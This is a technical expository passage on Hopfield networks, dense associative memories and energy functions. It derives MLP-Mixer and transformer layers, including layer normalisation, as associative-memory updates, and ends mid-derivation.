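# Neural network layers as associative memories: deriving MLP-Mixer and transformer blocks from Hopfield-style energy functions

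## Hopfield networks, MLP-Mixer blocks and transformer blocks

An associative memory is a system that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or corrupted version of it. The standard mathematical model is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield published in 1982. It consists of simple units, called neurons, with weighted connections between them. Each state of the network has an energy, a number that updates never increase, and the network settles into a state that no further update changes. If nearby states move towards this state, it is called an attractor. To store a pattern, one chooses the connection weights so that the pattern becomes an attractor.

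Deep neural networks, such as those behind current image and language models, look quite different from Hopfield networks because the input passes once through a stack of layers. Yet the formulas for some of these layers match a single update of a Hopfield-style memory. Under conditions that vary from case to case, this is true of the small two-layer networks inside nearly every deep model, the attention mechanism of transformers, and the layers of an image model called MLP-Mixer. The implications of this match depend on what a Hopfield network guarantees and how much of that guarantee still holds in a deep network.

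### The 1982 network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, illustrated the aim of associative memory with a bibliographic reference. Given only "& Wannier, (1941)", or even the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)", a good memory should return the whole entry, a paper by Kramers and Wannier in *Physical Review*. Amari, Anderson, Kohonen and Little had already built related associative memories in the 1970s, as Dehghani (2026) recounts in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. Hopfield added an energy argument that proves the network settles, so there is no need to track each neuron.

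Take N neurons, each with a value σᵢ of +1 or −1. (Hopfield's own paper used 0 and 1, but the algebra is tidier this way.) There are M patterns to store, ξ_1 to ξ_M, each a list of N values of ±1. The connection between neurons i and j adds up how often the two agree across the patterns:

Tᵢⱼ = Σ_μ ξ_μi ξ_μj, with Tᵢᵢ = 0

The connections are symmetric, since swapping i and j leaves the sum unchanged. To recall something, set the neurons to the cue, then pick neurons one at a time in random order and give each the sign of its total input:

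σᵢ ← sign(hᵢ), where hᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ σⱼ

The energy is

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

When neuron i flips, only the energy terms containing σᵢ change. Each of them occurs twice, once with Tᵢⱼ and once with Tⱼᵢ. Because Tᵢⱼ = Tⱼᵢ, these terms add up to −σᵢhᵢ, and the flip changes the energy by 2σᵢhᵢ, where σᵢ is the value before the flip. A neuron flips only when σᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, so this change is negative and every flip lowers the energy. Since the network has finitely many states, the flipping has to stop.

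The proof requires symmetric connections, because if Tᵢⱼ and Tⱼᵢ differ, the terms no longer combine into the quantity that the neuron responds to. It also requires neurons to update one at a time. If two neurons have a connection of −1 between them and both start at +1, each receives an input of −1. Updating them together sends both to −1, then both back to +1, and so on forever. Dehghani stresses this limit on the theorem, and it matters for deep networks because a layer computes all of its outputs at once.

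The network can also settle into a state that isn't a stored memory. Hopfield ran a network of 30 neurons with 5 stored patterns from random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern (or its mirror image, which is always stable too), 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. When he started from a damaged memory instead, with up to 5 of the 30 neurons wrong, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. With 12 wrong, the rate fell to about 20%. Some of the unwanted stable states are blends of memories. For example, setting each neuron to its majority value across three stored patterns can produce a stable state, although in a large network its energy well is only about three quarters as deep as that of a real memory.

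Interference grows with the number of stored patterns. Suppose a network of N neurons stores M patterns and is exactly in pattern 1. Pattern 1 contributes about N to the input of each neuron, with the correct sign. Every other pattern contributes a random amount of typical size √N, and together they add noise of about √(MN). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about √(N/M), which depends only on the number of patterns per neuron, so capacity grows in proportion to N. Hopfield's simulations put the limit at about 0.15N. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, then derived a limit of about 0.14N using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. They also found that the stored patterns are the lowest-energy states only below 0.05 patterns per neuron. Between 0.05 and 0.14 patterns per neuron, the stored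 patterns are still attractors, but other states have lower energy.

The figure of 0.14 assumes random patterns and a very large network, and it allows a few wrong neurons in the recalled state. The network can store fewer patterns if recall must be perfect. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017) quote the classical results in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* as just under N/(2 ln N) patterns if a given pattern must be exactly stable, and half that if all of them must be. For a thousand neurons, the three criteria give roughly 140, 72 and 36 patterns.

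### Dense associative memories

If one substitutes the connection rule into the energy, it becomes, up to a constant,

E = −½ Σ_μ (ξ_μ·σ)²

where the dot product ξ_μ·σ measures how well the state matches pattern μ. It equals N for a perfect match and is of the order of √N for an unrelated pattern. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, located the capacity problem in the square. The energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory, so several half-matching patterns can outweigh one that matches well. They replaced the square with a general function F:

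E = −Σ_μ F(ξ_μ·σ)

To update neuron i, the network compares the energy at σᵢ = +1 and σᵢ = −1, with all other neurons held fixed, and chooses the value that gives the lower energy. This rule cannot raise the energy, whatever F is.

The earlier estimate extends to F(x) = xⁿ. When the network is on a stored pattern, flipping one neuron changes that pattern's term by Nⁿ − (N−2)ⁿ, or about 2nNⁿ⁻¹. The change in each unrelated pattern's term has a random sign and a size of order √(Nⁿ⁻¹), so the changes from M such patterns add up to about √M times that size. The memory stays stable as long as M is small compared with Nⁿ⁻¹. Capacity therefore grows linearly with N for n = 2, as in the classical network, quadratically for n = 3, and cubically for n = 4.

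A test of this used a network of 100 neurons holding 2,000 random patterns. The formula for error-free recall gives a capacity of about 11 patterns at n = 2, 360 at n = 3 and 7,240 at n = 4. Consistent with this, the network failed to reconstruct the memories at n = 2 and n = 3, while at n = 4 the results clustered sharply at perfect recovery. From n = 5 upwards, all 10,000 random starting states ended in a stored memory.

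Demircigil and colleagues went further and used F(x) = eˣ. They proved that such a network can store exp(αN) random patterns for any α below (ln 2)/2. That is nearly 2 to the power N/2, the square root of the number of possible network states. Even packed this densely, the wells are wide enough to correct errors. If a fraction ρ of the neurons start out wrong, with ρ below one half, the network can still recover the pattern, but the bound on α is lower and depends on ρ. For 10% errors, the bound is about 0.18. The theorem holds for large N, but as a rough illustration, 100 neurons could store around 10¹⁵ patterns if the cue is perfect and around 10⁸ if a tenth of it is wrong. The proof needs only one update of each neuron, so recall in this regime takes a single step.

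A dense memory has to store every pattern separately, as a row of an M × N matrix ξ, whereas the classical network combines them all in one N × N matrix of connections. In the usual physical implementation, a second group of "hidden" neurons responds to the match with each pattern. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) notes that capacity in that design is at most linear in the number of hidden neurons, and proposes a different design to avoid this limit. The exponential figures therefore describe how capacity grows with the number of visible neurons, and do not mean that exponentially many patterns fit into a fixed number of weights.

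The link to deep learning was already in the 2016 paper. When the match with the patterns is large, the difference between the two energies is close to a derivative, and the update becomes approximately

σ ← sign( ξᵀ f(ξσ) ), with f = F′

if one writes it for all neurons together. The matrix ξ compares the state with every pattern, f amplifies the good matches, and ξᵀ adds the patterns back together, weighted by how well they matched. Krotov and Hopfield used this to classify handwritten digits. They gave the memory 784 neurons for the pixels and 10 for the labels, held the pixels fixed, and updated the label neurons once. To a good approximation, that single update is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer: the pixel part of each pattern supplies the weights into the hidden layer, the label part supplies the weights out of it, and f is the activation function. The common activation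 function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, corresponds to an F that grows like x².

Their digit experiment also showed that the same formula can perform different kinds of computation. The network learned its patterns through training rather than by storing examples, and the patterns it learned depended on n. At n = 2 or 3, they looked like fragments that several digits could share, and many of them contributed to each decision. At n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of one, and for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images one pattern dominated, with no other reaching 90% of its contribution. Only the n = 30 case looks much like recalling a memory in the everyday sense.

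### The layers

The hidden-layer network in that experiment is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. As a component of larger models it usually has two matrices and returns a vector of the same length as its input:

MLP(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x)

For an input of length d and a hidden layer of width m, W₁ has shape m × d and W₂ has shape d × m. The activation function φ acts on each hidden value separately, and most versions also add a constant vector after each matrix. This computation clearly resembles ξᵀ f(ξσ), but the memory uses the same matrix twice, while training can make W₁ and W₂ unrelated.

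Modern architectures rarely apply an MLP on its own. Before it comes layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its spread (the standard deviation), then usually applies a learned gain γ and shift β to each coordinate:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / spread(x) + β

(The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.) After the MLP comes a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, so that the full step is

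y = x + MLP(LN(x))

The layer thus computes a change to x rather than a replacement for it, as does a small time step of a dynamical process.

MLP-Mixer is an image classifier made almost entirely of such steps. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, built it to show that an image model needs neither convolutions (small filters that slide across the picture) nor attention. The model cuts an image into S square patches and turns each into a vector of C numbers, called channels. The result is a table X with S rows and C columns. Each block changes this table twice:

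U = X + W₂ φ(W₁ LN(X))

Y = U + φ(LN(U) W₃ᵀ) W₄ᵀ

The first line is token mixing (a token is a patch). It acts on the columns, combining the values of one feature across all patches. The second line is channel mixing, which acts on the rows, combining the features within one patch. The function φ is GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. For Mixer-B/16, with images of 224 × 224 pixels and patches of 16 × 16, the sizes are as follows.

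| | Token mixing | Channel mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector | one column, length S = 196 | one row, length C = 768 |
| Hidden width | 384 | 3,072 |
| First matrix | W₁: 384 × 196 | W₃: 3,072 × 768 |
| Second matrix | W₂: 196 × 384 | W₄: 768 × 3,072 |
| Vectors sharing these weights | 768 columns | 196 rows |

Both steps normalise along the channels, that is, within each row. In channel mixing, the MLP therefore receives exactly the vector that LN has normalised. In token mixing, the MLP acts on the columns, which need not have zero mean or unit spread.

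Mixer is unusual in sharing its token-mixing weights across channels, but Tolstikhin and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement when they gave each channel its own token-mixing MLP. After pre-training on 300 million images, the largest Mixer reached 87.94% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, against 88.55% for a comparable transformer. The architecture was therefore competitive at the time, and it is a convenient test case for interpreting layers as associative memories because it is simple and uses only MLPs for mixing.

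The sizes in the table raise a difficulty for a naive version of that reading. If each row of the first matrix is a stored pattern, channel mixing stores 3,072 patterns in 768 neurons, or four per neuron, while the classical limit is about 0.14 per neuron. A steeper energy does not explain the gap, because GELU behaves like ReLU for large inputs and so corresponds to a roughly quadratic F. However, the classical limit is for random patterns, and trained weights are not random. The comparison therefore does not rule out the reading, but the capacity theorems cannot simply be applied to a trained layer.

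A transformer block works on the same kind of S × C table and keeps the channel-mixing MLP. The difference lies in the first step, where attention takes the place of token mixing. From the normalised table it computes three new tables, the queries Q, keys K and values V, by multiplying with learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V of shape C × d, so that each new table has shape S × d. The block is then

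U = X + softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V W_O

Y = U + MLP(LN(U)), applied to each row

The product QKᵀ is an S × S table that scores every token against every other. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Each token then receives the correspondingly weighted average of the values, which the d × C matrix W_O brings back to length C. In practice several such "heads" run side by side and the block adds up their outputs. (This is the arrangement with normalisation before each step; the original transformer had it after.)

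After training, a Mixer combines patches with the same weights for every image, while a transformer computes these weights from each input. An MLP's stored patterns would therefore be in its learned weights, and attention's would be in the other tokens of the current input. This view of attention rests on the fact that its formula exactly matches one update of a continuous dense memory when the keys and values are both the stored patterns.

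### Settling, or passing through once

A Hopfield network applies the same weights repeatedly until its state stops changing, whereas a deep network applies many sets of weights once each. Mixer-B/16, for example, has 12 blocks with two MLPs each. All 24 MLPs have different weights, and an image passes through each one once.

Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* that a network with ten layers has to give its answer after ten steps, however hard the question, while an associative memory can stop after five steps on an easy input and run longer on a difficult one. Once the memory has settled, its answer can also be read out at any later time. A deep network has to be read out at a specific layer, because the table after block 7 is not an approximation of the table after block 12.

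The energy argument is also weaker, because each layer has its own weights and therefore its own energy, if it has one at all. A step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next layer's. One would need either a single energy for the whole stack or a reason why the separate energies agree. A single step can still be enough for recall, however. The exponential memory of Demircigil and colleagues corrects its errors in one pass, and Krotov and Hopfield argued that for large n one update of the label neurons is usually enough to complete the recall.

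Someone who calls a layer an associative memory may therefore be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

The same-formula claim is that, for some stated choice of weights, activation functions and step size, the layer is algebraically identical to one update of an associative memory.

A layer has guaranteed descent if there is an energy function that its update never increases for any input. The guarantee may cover a single application of the layer or the result of repeated applications.

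The recall claim is that a trained network does its task by moving its internal state towards particular patterns stored in its weights or its current input, so that the output depends on which pattern the state approaches.

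## How activation functions define an energy

In *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, Krotov and Hopfield (2020) describe a network with two groups of neurons, in which the choice of activation functions determines the energy. Their argument differs from Hopfield's 1982 proof, which does not cover the continuous, simultaneous outputs of a deep network's layer.

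### Why the network has hidden neurons

Krotov and Hopfield wanted to remove a biological obstacle to dense associative memories. In the classical network, each weight Tᵢⱼ belongs to a connection between two neurons. With F(x) = x³, the energy of a dense memory expands to

E = −Σᵢⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ σᵢ σⱼ σₖ, where Tᵢⱼₖ = Σ_μ ξ_μi ξ_μj ξ_μk

so each weight joins three neurons at once. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples, and an exponential F brings in groups of every size. A typical synapse connects two cells.

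A counting argument suggested adding neurons to the model. N neurons have at most N² pairwise connections, and each synapse holds only a few bits. Describing one memory unrelated to the others takes roughly N bits, so these connections can store only about N such memories. A dense memory stores far more, so it must rely on additional synapses, and therefore additional neurons, that its energy formula leaves out.

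Krotov and Hopfield explicitly included these hidden neurons in the model, one for each stored pattern, so every connection joins just two neurons. They used "biologically plausible" to mean only that no connection joins more than two. They acknowledged that the model is unrealistic in another respect, since the synapse from a visible neuron to a hidden one must have the same strength as the physically separate synapse leading back.

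### The two equations

The network has N_v visible neurons with states v and N_h hidden neurons with states h. An N_h × N_v matrix ξ connects the two groups, and neurons within a group have no connections to each other. What a neuron passes on is its activation, g for the visible group and f for the hidden group. The states change according to

τ_v dv/dt = ξᵀ f(h) − v

τ_h dh/dt = ξ g(v) − h

Each state moves towards the input that it receives from the other group, at a speed set by the time constant τ_v or τ_h. As in the 2016 update rule, ξ compares the visible group with each stored pattern, and ξᵀ sends the patterns back, weighted by f. (The paper also allows a constant external input to the visible neurons, which makes no difference to the argument.)

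The activations come from two scalar functions, L_v(v) and L_h(h), called Lagrangians:

g = ∂L_v/∂v and f = ∂L_h/∂h

Requiring the activations to be the gradient of a function L is hardly a restriction if each neuron responds only to its own state, because L is then the integral of the activation function, summed over the neurons. It becomes a restriction when a neuron's activation depends on the whole group, as in softmax.

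### The energy and the Legendre transform

The energy has one term for each group and one for the interaction between them:

E = [v·g − L_v] + [h·f − L_h] − f·ξg

The interaction term is low when the active hidden neurons are the ones whose patterns match the visible activations. The bracketed terms are Legendre transforms, which are easiest to picture for a single neuron.

Plot the activation g against the state v for an increasing function that passes through zero, such as tanh. L_v is the area under the curve from 0 to v. The product vg is the area of the rectangle with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner on the curve at (v, g). Subtracting one from the other leaves the area between the curve and the vertical axis. If g rises by a small amount, this area grows by a thin horizontal strip of length v, so its derivative with respect to g is v. The general calculation is equally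 short. For a small change in the state,

d(v·g − L_v) = v·dg + g·dv − g·dv = v·dg

where the last term of the middle expression uses the definition of g as the gradient of L_v.

In other words, the Legendre transform describes the visible group in terms of its activations, and its gradient with respect to those activations is the state. The slopes of the whole energy follow at once:

−∂E/∂g = ξᵀf − v

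−∂E/∂f = ξg − h

These are the right-hand sides of the two equations of motion. Each group's state changes at a rate set by how steeply the energy falls as that group's activations change.

The match is deliberate, since Krotov and Hopfield chose the three terms to make the energy decrease. Lotito (2025), in *Neural Learning Rules from Associative Networks Theory*, describes the interaction term as "added by hand" and finds the name "Lagrangian" potentially misleading. In mechanics, a Lagrangian leads to an energy that stays constant, whereas here the energy decreases. Ota and Taki (2026) explain the difference in *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*. If activations are treated as positions and states as momenta, the network obeys only half of the usual equations of mechanics. The rule g = ∂L_v/∂v and its counterpart for f replace the other half.

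Hopfield had already used a term of this kind in 1984 for neurons with continuous values, but wrote it as an integral of the inverse activation function. Krotov (2021), in *Hierarchical Associative Memory*, points out that the Lagrangian form needs no inverse. This matters for softmax, which has no inverse because adding 5 to every input leaves the output unchanged.

### Why the energy never rises

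The proof differentiates the energy with respect to time, one term at a time. By the calculation above, the visible bracket contributes v·dg/dt and the hidden bracket contributes h·df/dt. The interaction term contributes

−(df/dt)·ξg − f·ξ(dg/dt)

and the second part of this is the same number as −(ξᵀf)·dg/dt. Collecting terms gives

dE/dt = −(ξᵀf − v)·dg/dt − (ξg − h)·df/dt

**This step uses the symmetry of the weights.** Differentiation produces ξᵀ in the first bracket. The weights leading out of the hidden neurons are also ξᵀ, so that bracket equals τ_v dv/dt. If those weights were a different matrix, there would be a leftover term that could have either sign. The second bracket equals τ_h dh/dt in either case.

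The chain rule now turns changes in activation into changes in state. Let H_v be the matrix of second derivatives of L_v, also called its Hessian, and H_h that of L_h. Then dg/dt = H_v dv/dt and df/dt = H_h dh/dt, so

dE/dt = −τ_v (dv/dt)ᵀ H_v (dv/dt) − τ_h (dh/dt)ᵀ H_h (dh/dt)

A matrix H is positive semi-definite if xᵀHx ≥ 0 for every vector x. The Hessian of a convex function is positive semi-definite everywhere, so if both Lagrangians are convex, neither term in dE/dt can be positive, and dE/dt ≤ 0.

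This proof allows all neurons to change at the same time, which the 1982 proof did not. It assumes continuous time, so it does not cover a layer that makes one large jump.

When each neuron responds only to its own state, the Hessian is diagonal and its entries are the slopes of the activation function. The Lagrangian is therefore convex exactly when the activation function never decreases. ReLU and tanh satisfy this condition, but GELU, the activation function in MLP-Mixer, does not. It decreases slightly as its input rises to about −0.75 and increases only after that. GELU still has a Lagrangian, but not a convex one, so the hidden term of dE/dt can be positive. In the adiabatic limit, where hidden neurons settle instantly, this term drops out and only L_v has to be convex.

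### From falling energy to convergence

An energy that never rises does not by itself make the network settle. A network with one visible neuron, one hidden neuron and ξ = 2 is enough to show why. Let g be the identity and f be tanh. The energy is

E = ½v² + [h tanh h − ln cosh h] − 2v tanh h

The energy has two minima, near v = 2 and v = −2, both with an energy of about −1.31, so the network can store one bit. If it starts exactly at v = h = 0, it stays there with energy 0, although this point is a saddle. If we replace tanh with the identity, the energy becomes ½v² + ½h² − 2vh, which falls without limit along the line v = h. From almost any start, the state then grows exponentially while the energy keeps falling, which is consistent with the theorem. The same happens with ReLU from any positive starting state.

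Krotov and Hopfield therefore also require an energy that is bounded below, and suggest a bounded activation function g for the visible neurons as one way to get it. If g is bounded, the inputs to the hidden neurons are bounded, and so are the hidden states, f and v. A bounded f works equally well, by the same argument with the two groups swapped, so tanh in the hidden neuron was enough in the example. ReLU and GELU are unbounded, so networks that use them in the hidden group need a bounded g, which layer normalisation can provide.

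Along a null direction of the Hessian, the state can move while the activations and the energy stay the same. Krotov and Hopfield warn in a footnote that a network might then cycle forever at constant energy, and recommend checking each choice of activation functions. This cannot happen in the two equations as they stand, with convex Lagrangians. If the energy is constant, both terms of dE/dt are zero, so g and f are constant too. The inputs ξᵀf and ξg are then fixed, and each state decays towards its fixed input, so any movement along a null direction dies out.

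Motion along a null direction may not die out if the decay term is changed. Suppose g is v divided by its length. Stretching v leaves g unchanged, so the direction of v is a null direction. As Krotov and Hopfield note, one can then delete −v from the first equation without invalidating the proof. Without that term, the length of v can grow forever at constant energy once the activations have settled. Ota and Taki show that the energy depends only on the direction of v for every visible Lagrangian that scales in proportion to its input, so that doubling v doubles L_v.

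Resting states can also form a continuous line or surface, and a network might creep along it by ever smaller drops in energy. *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) rules this out for step-by-step versions of a continuous dense memory. That memory's energy is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and an inequality due to Łojasiewicz then implies that the state approaches a single point. For Hopfield's 1984 network, van der Schaft (2026), in *Hopfield neural networks as port-Hamiltonian and gradient systems*, proves convergence to resting states if the activations cannot leave a bounded region and the second derivatives are strictly positive. S-shaped activation functions such as tanh satisfy both conditions.

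The time constants do not affect where the resting states lie, since they drop out of the equations when nothing is moving. They can, however, affect which resting state a network with given weights reaches from a given starting point, though Krotov infers otherwise. Suppose the one-bit memory starts at v = 1 and h = −1. If the hidden neuron is much faster, h jumps to 2 and the network ends near v = 2. If the visible neuron is much faster, v jumps to about −1.5 and the network ends near v = −2. The adiabatic limit can therefore change which memory a network recalls.

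### Which functions have a Lagrangian

The table gives the Lagrangians of four common activation functions, where x is the state of either group. The positive number β sets how steep the function is.

| Activation | Lagrangian L(x) | Group's energy, x·∇L − L | Null directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | ½ Σ xᵢ² | ½ Σ xᵢ² | None |
| ReLU | ½ Σ max(xᵢ, 0)² | ½ Σ max(xᵢ, 0)² | Any neuron with a negative state |
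| tanh(βx) | (1/β) Σ ln cosh(βxᵢ) | Between 0 and (ln 2)/β for each neuron | None |
| softmax(βx), with output p | (1/β) ln Σ exp(βxᵢ) | (1/β) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | The same shift of every state |

The *Lagrangians* documentation page for HAMUX, a software library for building such networks, lists these as well as others for the sigmoid, the exponential and layer normalisation.

The tanh row connects the new network to the older dense memory. As β grows, tanh(βx) approaches the sign function and the visible group's own energy shrinks to zero. If the hidden Lagrangian is Σ_μ F(h_μ) and the hidden neurons settle instantly, the total energy in this limit reduces to −Σ_μ F(ξ_μ·σ), which Krotov and Hopfield proposed in 2016.

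Not every function of a group has a Lagrangian. If g is the gradient of L, then the derivative of gᵢ with respect to vⱼ is a second derivative of L, and the order of differentiation makes no difference:

∂gᵢ/∂vⱼ = ∂²L/∂vᵢ∂vⱼ = ∂gⱼ/∂vᵢ

The matrix of these first derivatives, called the Jacobian, must therefore be symmetric. On any region without holes, a smooth function with a symmetric Jacobian is also the gradient of some scalar. Im, Belghanzi and Memisevic (2015), in *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders*, use this test to decide when a network that reconstructs its input has an energy. One of their examples is the vector field (−x + y, −x − y), which spirals into the origin. The derivative of the first output with respect to y is 1, but the derivative of the second with respect to x is −1, so no scalar has this field as its gradient. Adding up the slopes over one anticlockwise lap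 of the unit circle also shows this, because the total change is −2π, whereas a scalar would have to return to its starting value.

Functions that act on each coordinate separately always pass the test, because their Jacobians are diagonal. Dividing a vector by its Euclidean length also passes, because the derivative of output i with respect to input j is −vᵢvⱼ/‖v‖³ for i ≠ j, which is symmetric in i and j. Dividing positive numbers by their sum fails. At (1, 3), the derivative of the first output with respect to the second input is −1/16, while the derivative of the second output with respect to the first input is −3/16. Softmax also produces positive numbers that add up to one, but it passes, because the derivative of pᵢ with respect to xⱼ is −βpᵢpⱼ for i ≠ j.

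The activation functions must have symmetric Jacobians, but the network as a whole can have an energy even if the Jacobian of its dynamics is not symmetric. In the adiabatic limit, for example, the right-hand side of the visible equation is ξᵀf(ξg(v)) − v, and its Jacobian is generally not symmetric when g is nonlinear. The energy still decreases, but the asymmetry means that the update is not ordinary steepest descent in v. van der Schaft describes the same effect in Hopfield's 1984 network as steepest descent in the space of activations, with distances there measured by the inverse of the Hessian.

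### Building larger networks from the same parts

The proof does not depend on there being exactly two groups. Krotov collects all neurons into one vector x, with a single Lagrangian L, activations g = ∂L/∂x and a symmetric weight matrix W:

E = x·g − L − ½ g·Wg

The two-group network is the case where W contains ξ and ξᵀ as blocks and zeros elsewhere. Other patterns of zeros give a stack of many layers, in which each layer receives input from the layer below and feedback from the layer above. The feedback weights are the transpose of the forward weights. This scheme can include convolutions and average pooling (which replaces a patch of values with their mean), but not max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value).

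*A Universal Abstraction for Hierarchical Hopfield Networks*, the work that introduced HAMUX, turned this scheme into a set of building blocks. The 2025 tutorial by Krotov and colleagues sets out the mathematics. There are two kinds of component. A neuron layer has a state x, a convex Lagrangian and the activations x̂ that follow from it, and its energy is the Legendre transform x·x̂ − L. A "hypersynapse" is any scalar function of the activations of the layers that it connects. The total energy is the sum over all components, and each layer ℓ obeys

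τ_ℓ dx_ℓ/dt = −∂E/∂x̂_ℓ

The energy never increases, because each layer contributes (∂E/∂x̂_ℓ)·(dx̂_ℓ/dt) to its rate of change, which equals −τ_ℓ (dx_ℓ/dt)ᵀ H_ℓ (dx_ℓ/dt) and is never positive. Symmetric weights don't have to be assumed separately, because they follow from the form of the energy. For example, the simplest synapse between two layers adds the term −ŷ·Ξx̂ to the energy. Differentiating this term with respect to ŷ gives layer y the input Ξx̂, and differentiating with respect to x̂ gives layer x the input Ξᵀŷ, so both directions use the same weights.

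This freedom makes the method useful beyond the original network. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) lists convolutional networks, MLP-Mixer, a transformer variant and diffusion models among the architectures whose energies researchers have derived with such techniques. The paper also drops the restriction that motivated the 2020 model by allowing a hypersynapse to join any number of layers at once and contain its own nonlinear functions. The remaining requirement is that if one layer affects another through a synapse, the same synapse must carry a signal back.

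## Layer normalisation as a constraint in the energy

In this framework, layer normalisation is the activation function g of the visible neurons. Each output depends on the whole input vector, so the Lagrangian cannot be a sum over separate neurons. The Lagrangian that produces layer normalisation adds no term of its own to the energy and only limits which activations are possible.

### From the spherical memory to layer normalisation

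Krotov and Hopfield described three special cases of their two-group network. The third, model C or the "spherical memory", uses the length of the visible state as its Lagrangian:

L_v = √(Σᵢ vᵢ²) = ‖v‖, which gives g = v/‖v‖

They noted that neuroscientists have long studied this operation as divisive normalisation. It is also nearly the same as RMSNorm, a simplified layer normalisation that skips subtracting the mean. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes RMSNorm, before its learned gain, as moving a vector of N numbers along its own direction to the sphere of radius √N. Model C does the same with a sphere of radius 1.

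In a one-page note, Tang and Kopp (2021) changed this Lagrangian so that it subtracts the mean v̄ first:

L_v = √(Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²)

The first version of the note prints the formula without the square. That must be a misprint, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so without the square L_v would be zero for every v. *Hierarchical Associative Memory, Parallelized MLP-Mixer, and Symmetry Breaking* (Karakida, Ota and Taki, 2024) prints the formula with the square.

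Let **1** be the vector of ones and c = v − v̄**1** the centred state, so that L_v = ‖c‖. The gradient is

g = c/‖c‖

Layer normalisation without gain and shift gives √N times this unit-length vector, because it divides by the root mean square rather than the root of the sum of squares. Karakida and colleagues call the unit-length version "LayerNorm". Multiplying L_v by √N gives the exact formula without changing the argument, so we use the unit-length version for now.

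For v = (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3, so c = (−2, −1, 3) and L_v = √14 ≈ 3.74. Dividing c by L_v gives g ≈ (−0.53, −0.27, 0.80). As *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) explains, subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the plane of vectors whose components add up to zero, and dividing then fixes its length. The possible outputs form a circle for three neurons and a 766-dimensional sphere for the 768 channels of Mixer-B/16.

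### A group energy that is always zero

The visible group contributes v·g − L_v to the energy. Since c adds up to zero, v·c = c·c, and therefore

v·g = (v·c)/‖c‖ = ‖c‖ = L_v

The two terms cancel for every v. In the example, v·g = (−2 − 2 + 18)/√14 = √14, which equals L_v. The terms also cancel for any Lagrangian that doubles when its input doubles, including model C's.

If the hidden neurons settle instantly, so that h = ξg, the only energy left is

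E = −Σ_μ F(ξ_μ·g)

where F is the integral of the hidden activation function f. Krotov and Hopfield derived this energy for model C. It looks like the energy of a dense associative memory with the ±1 neurons replaced by a vector on a sphere.

This energy seems to have lost something. With the identity as the activation function, the visible group contributes ½‖g‖², which makes large activations expensive. Here nothing appears to hold g back. The missing restraint becomes visible if one treats g as a free variable and asks what each value of it costs. The tool for this is the convex conjugate, which extends the Legendre transform to values of g that no state v produces:

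L*(g) = the largest value of v·g − L_v(v) over all v

There are three cases for the layer-normalisation Lagrangian.

- If g does not add up to zero, take v to be a multiple of **1**. Then L_v is zero, while v·g can be as large as one likes. The cost is infinite.
- If g adds up to zero but is longer than 1, take v to be a multiple k of g. Then v·g − L_v = k‖g‖(‖g‖ − 1), which again grows without limit.
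- If g adds up to zero and has length at most 1, then v·g = c·g ≤ ‖c‖ = L_v. The difference is never positive, and v = 0 makes it zero. The cost is zero.

Layer normalisation therefore enters the energy as a hard constraint, which adds zero energy for activations inside the allowed ball and infinite energy for all others. Normalising v selects the point in this ball with the largest dot product with v. That point lies on the surface unless all entries of v are equal. In that case, every point in the ball has the same dot product with v, and the normalisation formula divides zero by zero.

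Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024) proved this in the opposite direction in *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, starting from the constraint and maximising the dot product under it to obtain layer normalisation. Their proof has μ in one place where it should have μ², but the result is correct. Earlier work had used normalisation in such networks but left its energy term implicit. Their networks normalise the memory's output, whereas an MLP-Mixer layer normalises the memory's input, but the energy as a function of g has the same form.

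The constraint bounds the energy from below, as a bounded g did in the last section. With ReLU hidden neurons, F(x) is at most ½x², and ξ_μ·g is at most the length of ξ_μ, so the energy cannot fall below −½ Σ_μ ‖ξ_μ‖². If F is convex, the lowest energy is the same whether g can lie anywhere in the ball or only on its surface, because −F is then concave and a concave function on a ball reaches its minimum somewhere on the surface.

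It is less clear whether the constraint improves a memory in practice. Santos and colleagues compared Hopfield layers with no normalisation, with division by length and with layer normalisation on three benchmarks for classifying collections of items. They reported clear benefits from both kinds of normalisation, but most of the changes were below one point on a 100-point scale. The largest was a gain of 2.7 points, on a benchmark where repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 or 3 points.

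### Null directions and the decay term

Layer normalisation discards two pieces of information about v. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states the corresponding symmetry: multiplying the input by a positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, leaves the output unchanged. The Hessian of L_v shows this for small movements. Applied to any vector x, it gives

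H_v x = (x − x̄**1** − (g·x)g) / ‖c‖

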